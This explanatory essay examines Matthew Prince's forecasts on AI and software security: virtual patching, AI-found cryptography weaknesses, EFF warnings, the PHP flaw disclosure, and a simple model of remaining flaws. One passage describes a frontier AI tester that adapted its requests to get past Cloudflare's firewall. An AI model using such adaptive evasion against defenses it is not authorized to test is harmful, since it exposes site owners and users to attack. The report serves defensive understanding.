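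A virtual patch works only if the rule recognizes the attack. One rule can block a thousand exploits that share a telltale pattern, but a model can learn from each blocked request and rewrite the next until something gets through. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026), published on September 29, describes a tester that adapted its requests according to what the company's firewall had blocked or let pass. Across six categories of attack, the tester found gaps that Cloudflare considered worth fixing. Cloudflare also gives each request an attack score from a model trained on past attacks, which can catch some variants that no rule describes.

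Rules at the proxy can't stop an attack that takes another route, such as through an infected laptop inside the company. A mistake can also spread through the network as fast as a good rule, as Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 showed. Virtual patching gives programmers time to repair the software properly, but owners who use it as a substitute for that repair remain exposed.

Prince wants to automate more of this work. On September 3, 2026, Cloudflare announced a service built with OpenAI, whose models include GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is specialized for security. The models search a customer's code for flaws, and Cloudflare compares the findings with live traffic to see which flaws attackers are trying to exploit. It can then prepare a firewall rule for immediate protection while the models draft a patch for the customer's programmers. Prince presented the service as a move away from "chasing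 patches one vulnerability at a time" and said teams fighting AI-driven attacks by hand were losing.

The comparison with live traffic may be the most useful part. A company with 3,000 reported flaws can't repair them all at once, and evidence that attackers are trying to exploit one is a good reason to fix it first. That evidence can't be the only guide, because a flaw that nobody has attacked yet may be the most serious. The service is also less automatic than Prince's remarks suggest, because a person must approve each rule or patch before it takes effect. That is a sensible precaution after what happened with the patches Mythos wrote, but it means the slowest step still depends on people. Cloudflare offered the service by invitation to selected large customers, so at launch it didn't help the small sites that are least able to patch quickly.

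### Cryptography

In December Prince extended his warning to the mathematics behind encryption. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on problems that are hard to solve without a secret key. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers multiply to give a much larger number. Nobody has proved that such problems must be hard. A new mathematical technique could make one of them easy, and everyone using the encryption method based on it would then have to replace that method, because fixing a few lines of code would not restore the protection.

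For years governments and companies have feared that quantum computers would break modern encryption, and have been moving to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist them. Prince told Nolan on December 1 that historians might decide the world had really been preparing for "post-AI cryptography". He expects AI to produce many mathematical discoveries, some of which will force changes in encryption. He said the breakthroughs AI labs had announced so far were "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption, and that any lab with such a result would have to share it very carefully instead of publishing it straight away.

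The next day the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use today. The NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Cloudflare, Anthropic, OpenAI and five other large technology companies urged all organizations to do the same. Officials did not describe the discoveries but said they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

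Prince was blunter that day, writing on X, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He said Cloudflare had been briefed on something that was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details. His remarks the day before were about published work, so they are compatible with this. When someone asked whether the labs had broken the new quantum-resistant methods, he replied that there were "things worse than that", and later deleted the reply. In another post he wrote that "we're not doomed" and that there was time before anyone released the techniques.

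Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*, called it reckless to spread sensational warnings without details, and accused Prince of using the moment to raise his company's standing. Cloudflare's shares rose 15% the following day. Prince had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them could have helped attackers. That doesn't justify the deleted reply, which added alarm without telling anyone what to do. The agencies and seven other companies also advised changing encryption sooner, so the case for doing so doesn't depend on Prince's word.

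Some of the confusion came from separate results that Anthropic had published earlier that week. Its AI had found weaknesses in some lattice cryptography, a family of newer methods based on grids of points in many dimensions and meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic said these findings posed no real-world risk for now. The official warning was based on different, undisclosed discoveries, so Anthropic's statement is no reason to dismiss it, and the warning doesn't show that anyone can break lattice methods.

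Virtual patching is little help against a broken encryption method, because someone who has copied encrypted messages can decode them on their own computer without sending a request that a firewall could block. Cloudflare can change the encryption on connections that pass through its network, and has offered post-quantum encryption there since 2022. Banks, governments and software makers have to replace the rest themselves. Prince's two-year estimate is for finding and fixing software flaws and doesn't cover that work.

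## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

Prince thinks defenders will gain more from AI than attackers once the two bad years are over. In an interview on December 1, 2026, he told Nolan that "the real story is that software is getting safer" and that models such as Mythos are so good at finding old flaws that they will eventually find them all.

He had given investors a fuller version in June, in a talk transcribed as *Cloudflare Day 2026* (2026). He expected a flaw as bad as Log4j, which he called one of the worst of the past ten years, to appear at least once a month and perhaps once a week. He expected a "flip" after about two years, when people would notice that bugs had become much harder to find.

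Prince's optimism goes back at least to 2025, but his reasons and timing have changed. When he announced Defensive AI in 2024, he said that defenders had to use AI, which did not imply that they would win. At the DLD conference in 2025, he was optimistic that AI would improve security, according to DLD News, and in a podcast that year he thought defenders were already improving faster than attackers. At the time, he mostly talked about detecting attacks in traffic. By June 2026, he was arguing that AI would remove the flaws themselves, and he expected the benefit to come in about two years.

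### The argument

Prince's view depends on four claims:

1. AI models will find the flaws that have been in software for years.
2. People will fix the flaws that the models find.
3. New flaws will not replace the old ones.
4. Companies that see a lot of traffic will learn faster than attackers do.

Software will become safer if models find the old flaws, people fix them, and few new ones appear. The claim about traffic matters mostly while many programs still have flaws and need a firewall to protect them.

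The best argument for his view is that AI could help defenders use an advantage they have always had. A company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees the program. Once it fixes a flaw, every later copy normally includes the fix, and an attacker's exploit works only on targets that haven't installed the patch. Most code never got a thorough search because expert labor was too expensive. If AI makes the search cheap, a company can check a whole program before releasing it, and attackers who later use the same models will find little.

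### Two warnings

At a conference on December 4, 2025, Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said he expected attackers to put AI to use faster than defenders because customers adopt new defenses slowly (Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, 2025). A company has to approve a security supplier, give it access and connect its tools to existing systems, while a criminal can start using a new model the same day. For example, Palo Alto Networks' own developers were not yet using AI coding agents, because Arora didn't know which models the agents used and would not risk exposing code that protects 82,000 companies.

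This claim is about the next few years, and Prince could accept it, since slow customers do eventually adopt new tools. It would count against his long-run view only if the delay were permanent, with each new generation of models reaching attackers before defenders had finished installing the last one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) issued its warning on October 23, 2026, two days after PHP2Shell was disclosed. In *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, Quintin and McKinney (2026) explained that finding severe flaws used to be expensive and require years of training. Flaws that could cripple the whole internet used to appear only every few years, but in October several appeared within two weeks.

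*Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026) compares EFF's figures on newly recorded software flaws with other counts. The US government's catalog held about 400,000 records going back to 1988, including 13,000 added in October. EFF calculated that 3% of all recorded flaws had been found that month, with a week of the month left. According to TechSpot, EFF also said that nearly a quarter of the recorded flaws dated from 2026. The security firm Brandefense counted 86,533 new records in 2026 by October 25, compared with 48,151 in all of 2025, so the daily rate had more than doubled.

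These figures overstate the change somewhat. Part of the growth comes from organizations cataloging flaws more thoroughly and adding old ones, so some of the flaws recorded in October were found earlier. EFF also called all the recorded flaws critical, although their severity varies widely. Even so, a doubling within a year is hard to explain by better record-keeping alone.

Much like Prince, EFF expects security to get worse before it gets better. They differ mainly on the remedy. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) calls for companies to give money and staff to the small teams that maintain the free software they depend on. In November, *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) pointed to long-established security practices as an answer to much of what seems new about AI attacks.

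Other warnings cover an even shorter period. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a small conference in October where many people predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Someone could believe all of these warnings and still agree with Prince about 2030.

### How many flaws remain

Suppose a group of widely used programs contains 1,000 hidden flaws (the numbers are invented). Every six months, people find and fix half of the remaining flaws, and programmers then add some new ones. The table shows how many are left.

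| New flaws every six months | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 550 | 325 | 213 | 156 | 100 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 650 | 625 | 600 |

With 50 new flaws per period, the number of flaws falls quickly and then levels off at 100, where removing half of them each period exactly offsets the 50 that programmers add. With 300 new flaws per period, it levels off at 600. In general, the long-run level is the number of new flaws per period divided by the share of existing flaws that people remove each period.

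Searchers are equally good in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the new flaws. If programmers added more than 500 flaws every six months, the programs would end up less safe than they started.

Prince also predicted in December that announcements of new flaws would more or less stop, which is harder to achieve than safer software. In the long run, people find as many flaws per period as programmers add. If programmers add 300 flaws every six months, announcements would fall from 500 at the start to 300 and stay there. If people removed 90% of the remaining flaws each time instead of half, the number of hidden flaws would level off at about 333, but there would still be 300 announcements every six months. Software could therefore become much safer without the announcements stopping.

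### New code and new flaws

AI now writes a lot of new code, and Prince expects that code to have few bugs, but there is evidence against this. Miller (2026) reported in *AI is changing cybersecurity in quick and terrifying ways* that AI has already created new vulnerabilities that other AI then exploits. Arora used the phrase "the Wild West from a security perspective" to describe AI startups and "vibe coding", in which people have a model write software and often don't read the result. He said AI developers neglect security because a company that spends more than 2% of its time on it falls behind its competitors.

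The amount of code matters as much as its quality. If AI halves the number of flaws in each thousand lines of code but people produce three times as much code, they add 50% more flaws than before.

Prince's best reply is that the models can also check new code before its release. He told investors that Cloudflare had trained a model on ten years of records of its technical incidents. An agent now checks every code release and settings change, and the rate of incidents, he said, "falls off a cliff". He gave no figures, and fewer technical incidents don't necessarily mean fewer security flaws. Still, a careful company might keep new flaws out this way. A hobbyist who publishes a program written by a chatbot may not check it at all, so the number of new flaws could fall sharply at some companies and rise everywhere else.

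Old code can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it. An audit in 2024 found signs of the PHP problem, but nobody could find a way to exploit it. In EFF's account, researchers using the latest models rediscovered the problem in August 2026 and found a way to exploit it. Because a stronger model can find a way to exploit a bug that looked harmless, "all the flaws" means all those that today's models can recognize. The next generation may find more in code that earlier models had cleared.

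On the other hand, several teams finding the same flaw is a hopeful sign. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, credits the security firms Calif and Wiz as well as OpenAI with finding this one. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, the program probably contains about 200 flaws of the kind they can find. If they share only one, there may be 10,000. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are much easier to find than others, and one shared discovery proves little. But the share of repeated finds would test Prince's claim better than the number of records, which rises whether people are working through the old flaws or programmers are replacing them with new ones.

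### Whether repairs reach everyone

The PHP case also shows that finding a problem doesn't guarantee a repair. According to EFF, the maintainers gave the problem low priority after the audit because they saw no way to exploit it, and it stayed in the code for two more years. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed its security team's decision process and lack of resources.

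AI has added to that team's work. Between July 1 and October 21, 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and had to deal with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps check the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. A stranger can now use a few minutes to produce a convincing report that a maintainer may need an afternoon to disprove.

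Website owners then have to install the patch. On October 27, six days after the PHP release, The New Stack cited scans by the security firm Censys that found about 32.5 million PHP services with the version numbers of unsafe releases. Some of these services were probably safe, because suppliers of the Linux operating system often patch an old version of PHP without changing its number. But the scans could not identify the version of another 61.3 million services, so the true figure could also be higher.

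Older devices are harder to repair. Microsoft ended regular security updates for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, when it still ran on around 40% of Windows systems, according to Risky Bulletin's *Windows 10 reaches End-of-Life*. Home users could get further updates only if they enrolled. Many cheap cameras and routers have no such program. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernard L. Schwartz Annual Lecture With Matthew Prince of Cloudflare*, Prince explained that poorly secured devices affect other people too, because criminals constantly scan the internet for them, take them over, and sell them to more sophisticated attackers, who hide by routing their connections through them.

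The outcome in the earlier example is worse if people don't fix every flaw they find. Suppose they still find half of the remaining flaws every six months but fix only three in five of those. They then remove 30% of the flaws each period, and with 300 new ones appearing each period, the total stays at 1,000. The flaws they find but don't fix are also the most dangerous, because attackers can read about them.

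Far fewer flaws are known to have been exploited than are recorded. From the start of 2026 to October 23, the US agency CISA added 272 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to have been exploited. That is about three for every thousand new records, but the ratio is rough because the list includes older flaws. The list also leaves out flaws that were exploited without anyone noticing. If the number of recorded flaws doubles, break-ins won't necessarily double, but there will be many more patches to install.

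### Who learns of flaws first

AI companies have given some defenders a head start. Prince told investors that Cloudflare has had access to Mythos "from the beginning". AI labs also give Cloudflare early notice of unpublished flaws. In the PHP case, Cloudflare turned on firewall rules by default before the public disclosure (Cloudflare, 2026). The rules checked websites' replies as well as visitors' requests, to stop exposed data from reaching an attacker.

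But the head start is short. Anthropic released a version of Mythos with more safeguards on the day of Prince's talk in June, a few months after it had begun inviting companies to test the model. Leaks can shorten it further. The plan for PHP was to distribute the patch before announcing the flaws, but the secrecy broke down more than six hours early. Mowshowitz quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company had released repaired copies ahead of schedule, as explaining that one of the original researchers had told the company the previous Friday that something was coming in PHP, and that it found the flaw on its own that night. A criminal group with similar tools and the same hint might have found it just as quickly.

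Small projects and firms are usually not among the first to hear about a vulnerability. Cloudflare's early rules are a public benefit because they protect sites on its network, but most of the web does not use it. The remaining sites have to rely on another firewall or wait for the patch. Cloudflare engineers wrote that customers could immediately use every layer of the company's defenses against models like Mythos, and told everyone else that "the principles still apply".

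Outsiders gain when advance notice gives programmers time to finish a patch, because anyone can install it. But they may lose if attackers who fail against protected sites turn to easier ones. Prince says about 5% of the web has joined Cloudflare's network since July 2026. That would protect more sites but also make more of the web depend on one company's judgment and reliability.

There is less public evidence for Prince's claim about learning from traffic. In his 2025 Council on Foreign Relations lecture, he said that Cloudflare's machine learning had started to identify threats "that no human had identified before" about two years earlier, and now did so every day. In September 2026 Cloudflare described its newer products as parts of a "continuous learning loop". The idea is sound, but Prince did not say how many of these threats were serious or how often the system raised false alarms.

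Attackers can also learn from blocked requests, as Cloudflare's tests of its own firewall showed. The operator of a large network sees little of an attack used quietly against a single target. Cloudflare's early rules for PHP probably came more from researchers' advance notice than from anything it had learned from traffic. Prince's long-run forecast doesn't depend on this claim, though, because if programs had few flaws left, it would matter much less who was better at spotting attacks.

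### Cloudflare's commercial interest

Fear of AI attacks is good for Cloudflare's business. Its revenue grew 39% in the third quarter of 2026, beating analysts' forecasts by about $45 million, according to MarketWatch. This commercial interest is a good reason to check Prince's claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Brandefense's count supports his claim that discoveries have surged, and EFF, a nonprofit that doesn't sell security products, gives much the same warning about the near future. Claims that rest only on Cloudflare's word, such as the steep fall in incidents and the daily discovery of unknown threats, deserve less weight until the company publishes figures.

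Prince's long-run optimism is unusual for someone selling security, who would normally say that the danger will keep growing. He told investors that companies selling only security would have two exciting years, after which the business "kind of maybe fades away". Customers who believed him might hesitate to sign a ten-year security contract with anyone, including Cloudflare.

Still, Prince's forecast suits Cloudflare better than it suits most of its rivals. Cloudflare also sells faster connections and a platform on which developers build and run software. Prince expects security to become a standard part of such platforms, a change that would hurt specialized security firms the most. Arora's gloomier view also suits his company, since his remedy was for customers to bring in Palo Alto Networks sooner, and Axios called his warning partly a sales pitch.
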